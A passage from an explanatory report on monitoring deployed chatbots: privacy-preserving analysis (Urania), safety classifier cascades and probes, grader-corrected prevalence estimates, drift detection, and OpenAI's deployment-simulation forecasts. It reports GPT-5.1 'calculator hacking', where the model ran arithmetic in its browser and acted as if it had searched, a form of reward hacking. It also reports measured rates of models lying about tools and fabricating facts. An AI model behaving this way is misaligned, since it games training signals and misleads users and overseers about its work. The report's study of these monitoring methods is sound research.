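The number ε is called the privacy budget, and smaller values give more privacy. δ is a small allowance for exceptions and can be zero. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0, including Ines's conversation can make any result at most 4% more likely. With ε = 5, including it could make some results 148 times more likely. In the worst case, an attacker could then raise their estimate of the chance that her conversation was in the data from 0.1% to about 13%.

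The usual way to do this is to add random noise. Suppose there are 412 refund claims with Ines's and 411 without it. The company shifts the count up or down by a random amount, typically a few units, and publishes 409. That figure could easily have come from either count, so it reveals very little about whether Ines's claim was included.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, applied this to chatbot conversations at Google. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several differentially private methods, treats Urania as a differentially private version of Clio. It works as follows:

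1. A model summarises each conversation and turns the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A noisy version of k-means finds the cluster centres.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200.
5. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
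6. A model writes a description from those keywords alone.

For Ines's cluster, the keywords might be "refund", "letter" and "travel". Even if "epilepsy" were on the list and the model assigned it to her conversation, the noise added to each count would hide a single mention. In the strictest configuration, that noise typically changes each count by about 7. The model that writes the description is never given her conversation, so it can't repeat a detail from it, even if someone has planted instructions in the data.

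Urania protects privacy but loses detail. Liu and colleagues ran it on a public set of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
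| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. Between "very low" and "low", the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Some kinds of conversation apparently disappeared altogether, though Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which. Rare topics, which are often the ones a safety team most needs to see, are the most likely to disappear because differential privacy hides small contributions.

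The individual summaries fared better. A model that compared the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored them separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so it was choosing Urania's over other poor summaries.

Even the "high" setting offers a weak privacy guarantee. Privacy budgets add up, and the cluster sizes and the keyword list each used another 1, for a total of 5. That total allows the 148-fold change in the example above, even though these experiments lost most of the topics.

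More data helps, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million real conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, Google's chatbot. They obtained roughly 800 clusters, averaging about 2,600 conversations each, with a total ε of at most 0.04. If a single count used the whole privacy budget, the noise would typically be about 35, which is small relative to a cluster of 2,600 but larger than a cluster of 30. Random sampling also makes a low ε easier to achieve, since a conversation outside the sample can't affect the result.

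The team could see, for example, that people who made images for social media started again with nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. But the noise ruled out precise comparisons of the language people used for different purposes.

The guarantee in both studies covers one conversation, but people who confide in a chatbot usually do so more than once. If Ines had 100 conversations about her epilepsy in the data, their combined ε could reach 100 × 0.04 = 4, which allows a 55-fold change. Liu and colleagues list protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. The guarantee also applies only to what the company publishes, so it doesn't limit how long the company keeps the original conversations or which employees can open them.

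### Privacy makes mistakes harder to find

The rules of Anthropic Insights bar analysts from reading any conversations, which also keeps them from checking their results. Suppose the tool reports 8,000 conversations in which Claude dismissed a user's worries. An analyst who could read 50 of them would know within a few hours whether the description was fair.

Liu and colleagues also faced this problem with Urania, which has a formal privacy guarantee. To judge its summaries, they had to know which conversations belonged to each summary, but publishing those links would have broken the guarantee. They could use the links for the evaluation because the chats were already public.

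Differential privacy can't fix mistakes of this kind either. Analysts know how much noise they have added, so they can calculate how far off it is likely to make a count, but they don't know how often the model has misjudged a conversation. If Claude calls too many answers sycophantic, adding noise to the total will protect users' privacy but won't correct the overcount.

Researchers have several partial substitutes for reading real traffic. Anyone can read public chats, but they come from different people with different needs. Invented chats have known answers but are tidier than real ones. Researchers could also read volunteers' conversations, but volunteers are a biased sample. In the 2024 paper's most direct check, staff read 200 real conversations and their summaries.

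A company could do the same for every question in a study. A small authorised team would read a random sample of conversations, mark Claude's answers right or wrong, and publish only the error rate, which would reveal almost nothing about any individual. If the team found 20 mistakes in 200 conversations, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take about 4 percentage points. A sample of that size would probably expose a question as faulty as the one Anthropic removed from Oxford's results. But Anthropic allows staff to open conversations only for limited purposes, such as enforcing its rules, and some users would reasonably object to adding research. A company could ask users for permission first, but those who agreed would again be a biased sample.

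## How can rare or changing behaviour be measured in heavy traffic?

A sample of 200 conversations can show that a grader is wrong one time in ten, but it would almost certainly contain no example of behaviour that occurs in one message in 100,000. A service with 100 million messages a day would still have 1,000 such cases each day. To find them, a company has to run a classifier on all its traffic, and even an excellent classifier will be wrong about most of the messages it flags.

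### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 of 100 million messages are harmful. A classifier with a sensitivity of 95% flags 95% of the harmful messages, or 950. If its specificity is 99.9%, it passes 99.9% of the harmless messages and flags the other 0.1%, which makes about 100,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 950 out of about 100,950, or 0.9%.

In a laboratory test where half the messages were harmful, 99.9% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful. Better sensitivity wouldn't help much in deployment, since catching every harmful message would add only 50 correct alarms. To make half its alarms correct, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.999%.

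### Cascades and their running costs

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and sends what it flags to a slower, more accurate model grader, which in turn sends what it flags to people. Suppose the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

| Stage | Messages read | Harmful messages flagged | False alarms | Precision |
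|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 100 million | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Model grader | About 101,000 | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

If one person can check 200 alarms a day, the company now needs about 10 reviewers instead of 500. But the cascade's overall sensitivity has fallen to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, so 145 harmful messages a day never reach a reviewer.

Assuming that the two stages make independent mistakes is optimistic. Both might wrongly flag a pharmacist's question about lethal doses, for example. If the grader repeated 10% of the classifier's false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would receive 10,000 false alarms and precision would drop to about 8%. A company should therefore measure the grader's specificity on messages that the classifier has flagged, because it will probably be higher on ordinary traffic.

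Companies tend to set the first stage of monitoring to flag too many messages rather than too few, because later stages can't recover what it misses. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that flag messages about biology or self-harm, which a model called Safety Reasoner then judges against a written policy. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute for this reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

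Anthropic has published more detail about classifiers meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation increased compute costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared later designs with a previous-generation system that used separate classifiers for prompts and answers.

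| Design | Compute (last generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the larger one cost three times as much per message as the smaller one but processed only about 10% of the traffic. The smaller one, which ran first on every message, accounted for about 77% of the total cost, so further savings had to come mainly from it.

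An activation probe lets that stage run with almost no extra computation. It is a small program that uses the numbers a language model already computes while processing a message, so it doesn't need a second language model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B.

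Anthropic tried the probe design in a shadow deployment, which processes real requests without affecting the answers, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates the extra compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. A flag rate of 0.05% is low enough for users to tolerate, but it still produces 50,000 flags per 100 million messages. If only one in 100,000 requests were harmful, at least 98% of those flags would be wrong.

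*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost over 10,000 times less than language-model classifiers. A cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars were wide and most overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

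Probes can also fail when traffic differs from their training data. When trained only on short prompts, the simplest design that Kramár and colleagues tried missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. A better design with the same training limit missed 3% of those in very long prompts. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

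These costs aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's figures cover one narrow subject, while OpenAI's 16% is a share of all compute in launches where Safety Reasoner may also have checked images or video. Together, they show that a company can afford to screen every message for a few serious harms. Having a language model fully review every message is much more expensive. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price of $0.00156 per item for a strong model grader, so grading 100 million messages a day would cost $156,000 a day.

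### From a grader's count to a true rate

A cascade is useful for catching cases, but its alarms are a poor count of them. In the example it raised 1,855 alarms for 1,000 harmful messages, and only 855 of the alarms were correct. The share that a grader flags, p, depends on the true rate θ and on both kinds of mistake:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

When behaviour is rare, false positives dominate this sum. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half the items it flags are false positives. Their team at Pinterest therefore tunes its grader mainly to avoid false positives.

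A company can correct the count with a small sample that people have labelled. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the grader's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the grader's result on the full traffic. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σⱼ (gⱼ − hⱼ)

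Here p̂ is the share of a large unlabelled set that the grader flags, m is the number of items people have labelled, and gⱼ and hⱼ are the grader's and the person's verdicts on item j, each 1 or 0.

Suppose the railway from earlier wants to know how many of its chatbot's answers are unhelpful. A grader reads 100,000 answers and flags 24%. Staff label another 500, chosen at random, and find 100 unhelpful ones. The grader catches 90 of these and also flags 25 good answers, so it flags 115 in total, or 23% against the staff's 20%. The corrected estimate is

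24% − (23% − 20%) = 21%

The margin of error comes from both sets:

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + Var(g − h)/m

With n = 100,000, the left-hand term is tiny. The grader and staff disagreed about 35 of the 500 answers, which gives the corrected estimate a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. The staff labels alone would give 20%, plus or minus 3.5 points. Without the grader, the railway would have to label more than 1,100 answers to get the same margin as the corrected estimate.

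This advantage disappears for rare behaviour, because the noise in the corrected estimate depends on how often the grader and people disagree, while that in a plain human count depends on how common the behaviour is. If 1% of answers were unhelpful and the disagreement rate stayed at 7%, the corrected estimate would require about seven times as many labels as the plain count for the same precision.

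A tuned version avoids most of this loss by adding a weight λ:

θ̂ = h̄ + λ(p̂ − ḡ)

Here h̄ and ḡ are the shares of the labelled sample that people and the grader flag. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The company chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor grader gets little weight. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no method is more precise than the tuned version for yes-or-no labels in large samples.

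The correction is unreliable in small samples. The evalstats software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human labels, because earlier work found that prediction-powered inference sometimes does worse than classical methods when there are very few labels. That minimum is far too low for rare behaviour. If 1% of answers are bad, a random sample of 15 has an 86% chance of containing none.

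An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the equation for p directly:

θ̂ = (p̂ + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the railway example, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 375/400, or 93.75%, so the estimate is 21.2%. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J, so a weak grader gives unreliable estimates.

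The grader's error rates can change from one model to the next, so they need to be measured again for each. Suppose the railway's next chatbot gives unhelpful answers 25% of the time, but writes so smoothly that the grader catches only 60% of them. The grader then flags 19.7% of all answers. With the old error rates, the formula estimates that 16% are unhelpful, so the new chatbot appears better than the old one when it is worse.

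In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real test data. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading one small model's answers but only 0.09 when grading another's. A comparison that assumed shared error rates on these questions ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model, which means paying for new human labels with every release.

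### Behaviour that almost never appears

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of labels by labelling a larger share of the suspicious conversations. Suppose a classifier gives a high risk score to 10,000 of a million conversations, and staff have time to label 2,000. They draw 1,000 at random from the high-risk group and 1,000 from the rest. Each labelled conversation represents 10 in the high-risk group or 990 in the rest. If staff find 40 harmful conversations in the high-risk group and none in the rest, the estimate is 400 in a million. A random sample of 2,000 from all the conversations would probably have contained at most one harmful conversation.

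Pinterest uses a more flexible version to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant ensures that items with low scores can still enter the sample. Dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection removes the bias from this uneven sampling. The same daily sample can provide separate estimates by country, age of content or part of the site.

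The remaining uncertainty lies in the group that looked safe. Finding no harmful conversations among 1,000 doesn't mean there are none in the other 989,000. If the true rate is r, the chance that n random items are all harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

upper limit on r ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

For the low-risk group, the upper limit is 3/1,000, or 2,970 harmful conversations, more than seven times the number estimated in the high-risk group. The classifier made it much easier to count harmful conversations among those it flagged, but gave no information about the ones it missed. To bring the limit down to about 300, staff would have to read 10,000 conversations from the low-risk group.

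The same rule also limits what tests before release can show. If 1,000 dangerous questions produce no dangerous answer, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one message in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 random messages and find no examples of it. One person reading 200 a day would need 1,500 days. A grader with 80% sensitivity would need to read 375,000 messages, and people would have to check each message it flagged.

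The rule also assumes that the messages are independent. A sample of 300,000 messages from 1,000 users contains much less information than one message from each of 300,000 users.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts weekly users at more than 800 million, so even a small percentage of them is a large number of people.

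| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

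OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It also says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of such conversations. It published no margin of error or detection error rates. A calculation with invented error rates shows how much these could matter. Suppose the system flags 0.15% of users.

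| Harmless users wrongly flagged | Users at risk correctly flagged | True share | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.28% | 2.2 million |
| 0.05% | 80% | 0.13% | 1.0 million |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.06% | 0.5 million |

All three systems would look very accurate in an ordinary test. Errors also accumulate when a company counts users with at least one flagged message instead of counting messages. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, a user who sends 100 harmless messages a week has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly counted that week. The order of magnitude of OpenAI's estimates is plausible, but a drop from 0.15% to 0.12% the following year could easily come from a better classifier.

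OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable, and they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure ChatGPT's failure rate in these conversations. The agreement rate applies to the quality of answers, not to how accurately OpenAI identifies people in crisis.

Because real cases are rare, OpenAI also relies on difficult test conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. On the mental health test, GPT‑5's share of compliant answers rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, so the remaining 8% is not an estimate of how often real users get a bad answer. Hard cases produce enough failures to compare versions, but measuring how often people encounter those failures requires a sample of real traffic.

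### Detecting a change

A company can check whether a rate has changed between two periods with a two-sample test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose health chats make up 10.0% of a million chats in March and 10.1% of a million in April. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant, but it hardly matters. When behaviour is rare, the test can easily miss a large change. If reviewers find 5 cases one week and 10 the next, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time, so a real doubling could go unnoticed. A company therefore has to decide in advance how large a change it cares about and collect enough cases to detect it.

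Two-sample tests can also compare whole messages. The company trains a small program to classify messages as coming from March or April, then tests it on messages left out of the training. If the program is right half the time, it has found no difference. If it is right 60% of the time, the traffic has changed, and the messages it classifies with the most confidence will often show how.

Such tests keep their stated false-alarm rate only if they are run once, but a dashboard runs them constantly. A company that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 20 independent days has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any fixed-sample test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise an alarm about a stable model. Li tried what he describes as the industry's default, a test on a rolling window that runs again with each new observation,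 and it raised alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

Sequential tests remain valid however often someone checks them. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary €1 and stakes part of it on each new score:

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(q − xₙ))

Here W is the wealth, q is the healthy average score, xₙ is the latest score, and λₙ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before it receives that score. If the average score hasn't fallen, the bets don't make money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. A company that waits for €20 before raising an alarm therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if it checks every second for years.

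Suppose the healthy average is 0.8, the bet size is 1, and every answer starts to score 0.7. The wealth then grows by 10% with each answer and passes €20 after 32 answers. Real scores vary, so detection takes longer.

This protection can delay detection. On a synthetic benchmark, Farran's monitor detected about as many changes as the strongest alternatives but took substantially longer to detect local ones. Li found that a single overall monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, even when a strong grader read 30% of the items, while separate monitors for each topic did. Separate monitors also increase the chance of a false alarm somewhere, so each needs a stricter threshold. With 50 topics, the threshold for each would rise from €20 to €1,000.

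Both kinds of test need a healthy period for comparison, and sometimes there isn't one. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance began to decline from the first turn of a conversation, so the detectors' baseline already included the decline. With false alarms held to 5%, the best detector caught only 6.7% of changes. In a set-up without this background decline, a method that adds up small shortfalls caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one model and 1 of 18 on another. A different method caught 11 and 16 respectively, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. The researchers had developed these rules on GPT-4o mini, and the rules worked poorly on the other models.

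Drift is even harder to detect when correct labels arrive late. When the railway chatbot predicts how long a refund will take, the railway learns the actual time only when it pays. Refunds paid within a week are the fast ones, so an early check would make the chatbot's estimates look too long. The railway can avoid this by comparing claims of the same age, such as April's and March's claims two weeks after each was filed, though it still has to wait those two weeks.

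If labels never arrive, the company has to create some to check the model against. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines a small set of true labels with many synthetic ones to watch for harmful shifts, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. For a chatbot, the true labels could be a few hundred new ones made by people each week.

### A changed model or changed use?

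An alarm about a rising failure rate may reflect only a new mix of requests, as in the earlier example of personal advice. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.5% of health chats and 0.05% of all others, and health chats grow from 10% to 20% of traffic. The total failure rate is

before: 0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 0.05% = 0.095%

after: 0.20 × 0.5% + 0.80 × 0.05% = 0.14%

Failures per million chats rise from 950 to 1,400, an increase of 47%. More people now get bad answers about their health, but returning to last month's model wouldn't solve the problem.

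Stratification, which means calculating the failure rate separately for each kind of request, divides the change into two parts. If s is the share of each kind and f its failure rate, then

change in total = Σ (s_new − s_old) × f_old + Σ s_new × (f_new − f_old)

The left-hand sum is the effect of changed use, and the right-hand sum is the effect of changed performance. If the failure rate in health chats had also risen to 0.6%, the overall failure rate would be 0.16%. Growth in health chats would account for 0.045 of the 0.065 percentage point increase, and worse answers for the other 0.02.

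Changes in use can also hide a decline in performance. If health chats then shrank from 20% back to 10% of traffic while their failure rate rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, the overall failure rate would fall slightly, from 0.14% to 0.135%. The dashboard would show an improvement even though health chats had become nearly twice as likely to fail.

Lenders have a similar problem, because a recession can raise defaults on all loans at once. The monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks whether those defaults fall on the loans the model rated as risky, so a general rise in defaults doesn't set it off.

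Stratification works only if the mix of requests within each category stays about the same. If people who used to ask about colds start asking about chemotherapy, the failure rate for health chats will rise without any change in the model. The fixed set of reference prompts described earlier helps detect this, because users can't change it. If the failure rate rises in real traffic but not on these prompts, the likely cause is a change in what people ask.

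Reference prompts should include difficult ones, because the same proportional change takes fewer answers to detect when failures are common. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in failures from 0.5% to 0.6%, a company would need about 87,000 answers from each period. With prompts that the model fails 30% of the time, it would need only about 1,000 from each period to notice an equivalent rise to 36%. The set should also include easy prompts, because hard ones may miss a decline that affects only easy questions. The company has to keep the prompts out of its training data and add new ones as uses change, while retaining the old ones for comparison.

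The grader can change too. If it runs on another company's model, an update may suddenly make it stricter, and the chatbot will seem to get worse. Li's solution is to have the current grader regularly rescore a set of anchors, which are stored answers that people have already labelled. Because the answers and labels never change, any shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the labels must come from the grader.

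| What changed | Failure rate within each topic | Fixed reference prompts | Human-labelled anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of topics | Same | Same | Same |
| Kind of question within a topic | Changes | Same | Same |
| Model or the system that runs it | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Grader | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Li tested the anchors with two real changes to a grader. When he replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, the monitor detected the grader change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the chatbot. When he gave the grader stricter instructions, the monitor identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Scoring the anchors and monitoring the chatbot together cost about 64% as much as having the strong grader read everything, or 21% in a less sensitive configuration.

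The method can miss a real decline in the chatbot if the grader changes at about the same time. When both alarms go off within a set window, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader, because a changed grader makes the chatbot alarm unreliable. The company can check for a decline by grading stored answers from before and after the alarms with the same version of the grader, or by having people grade them if the old version is gone.

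Several changes can still overlap, because drift can arise in any part of the surrounding system (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026). Banerjee and Raju propose a model that continually estimates how much of a system's risk comes from its data, hardware and algorithms. They acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to separate these sources, so a company should use the estimates only to decide where to look first.

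### Which methods have run on live traffic

The cascades have the strongest evidence from real use. Anthropic ran one in shadow deployment for a month, and OpenAI and Google have them in production. The new methods for detecting drift have much less evidence of this kind. Farran used a synthetic benchmark, and Banerjee and Raju give an illustrative example. Li used real changes to the grader, but took the data from two public datasets and partly simulated the declines in quality.

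Researchers prefer data in which they know exactly when the change happened, because they can then count missed and false alarms. Nobody knows this for certain in live traffic. A company could partly solve this by replaying a month of stored traffic with known faults added, such as answers from an older model in 1% of health chats, and checking how soon each monitor detected them.

Pinterest's system for measuring prevalence has run daily for over a year. It covers posts and images rather than chatbot conversations, but it also has to deal with rare cases and imperfect graders. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model is about 15 times faster than using only human reviewers and costs less than a tenth as much, at comparable quality. Before they introduce a new measure, they compare the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. Prevalence was only weakly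 correlated with confirmed user reports, so counting those reports would have been a poor way to estimate it.

The system alerts staff when a weekly change exceeds a preset size. The team is suspicious of sudden increases, because a grader's mistakes tend to push the rate of a rare event upwards. Before accepting an increase, the team runs the grader again on the same sampled items and sends experts the ones that most affect the estimate. If the grader caused the increase, the team remeasures the grader's error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days. Pinterest keeps the rates for sensitive subjects confidential, so outsiders can check the method in a published simulation but not the results.

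## Can past traffic predict how the next model will behave?

Developers want to know how often a new model will misbehave before anyone uses it. Most tests before release can't provide that figure, because developers fill them with prompts chosen to be difficult. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which gives the new model conversations that people have already had with the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on traffic from four ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

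### Replaying a conversation

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to compare two phone contracts, reads the answer, and then asks which is cheaper over two years. The old model replies and the conversation continues. To forecast how a new model will behave, OpenAI does the following:

1. It picks user messages at random from recent conversations, after automatically removing identifying details. If it picks the woman's second question, it keeps everything up to that question and discards the old model's reply and whatever came later.
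2. The candidate model writes its own reply to the question.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. A model grader with fixed instructions checks the replies for each known kind, such as claiming to have looked up prices without doing so. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same grader on real replies and compares the two rates.

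The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered unsafe or disallowed content, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a delusion. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to be working in the background.

The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business customers, API traffic, Temporary Chats and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover, for example, someone who uploads a contract for advice.

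Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 20 harmless replies in every 100,000, both the forecast and the later measurement will include those errors. A good match therefore shows that OpenAI predicted what its grader would flag, which is useful only as far as the grader is accurate.

### What an error of 1.5 times means

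OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so half were further off than that. If the real rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by a factor of 1.5 would be either 15 or 6.67.

The forecast for hateful content in GPT-5.4 had an error close to the median. The old model's rate was 17.9 per 100,000 replies. The replay predicted a rate of 25.1 for the new model, but the real rate was 39.0, about 1.6 times the prediction. A service with 10 million replies a day would have expected 2,510 hateful replies a day and produced 3,900. The forecast got the direction right, but it predicted a 40% increase when the rate more than doubled.

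Other forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to badly wrong (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 times |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 times |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times |
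| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |

Eight of the 11 forecasts for unsafe or disallowed content were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's main result is that the replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while its traditional test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, predicted 7 (54%). Three of the traditional test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the traditional test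 in 7. Counting the extremism cases as misses is fair, since a test that never finds a failure gives no warning, but the gap is based on very few comparisons.

A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. The replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Large changes matter most for safety, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will have them, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust.

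The forecasting method has yet to pass a strict test with forecasts made entirely before a model's release. OpenAI registered its first set on March 6, 2026, before it released GPT-5.4, and these did not significantly outperform either the traditional test or the old rates. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. These did beat the traditional test (p = 0.006), but the advantage weakened (p = 0.047) when the team corrected an error in the traditional test's estimates after seeing the results. To their credit, Williams and colleagues published all three versions, and they say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation.

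OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, the company would need 600,000 replies with no cases to rule out a behaviour at that rate. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial tests for rare and catastrophic failures.

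### A misbehaviour that no test was looking for

OpenAI researchers described an earlier version of the method in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". They reported that GPT-5.1, when asked for something like 15% of 240, might enter the calculation into its browser tool and then behave as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

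Nobody would think to write a test for calculator hacking, but a replay can find it because ordinary questions trigger it, even if the old conversations contain no examples. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic and it found the behaviour, so they conclude that the audit would have caught it before release. But they ran this check afterwards, and calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find something rarer or better hidden. The 21-fold error for GPT-5.4 concerned the same behaviour, so a replay can reveal a problem and still give a badly wrong estimate of its frequency in a later model.

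OpenAI first piloted the method for a release with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some violations. The later paper reported a rate of 63.4 per 100,000. If the graders were comparable, the published forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.4, despite the extra safeguards. An error of that size is tolerable for OpenAI's main use of these estimates, which was to check for serious deterioration.

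### Replaying the work of coding agents

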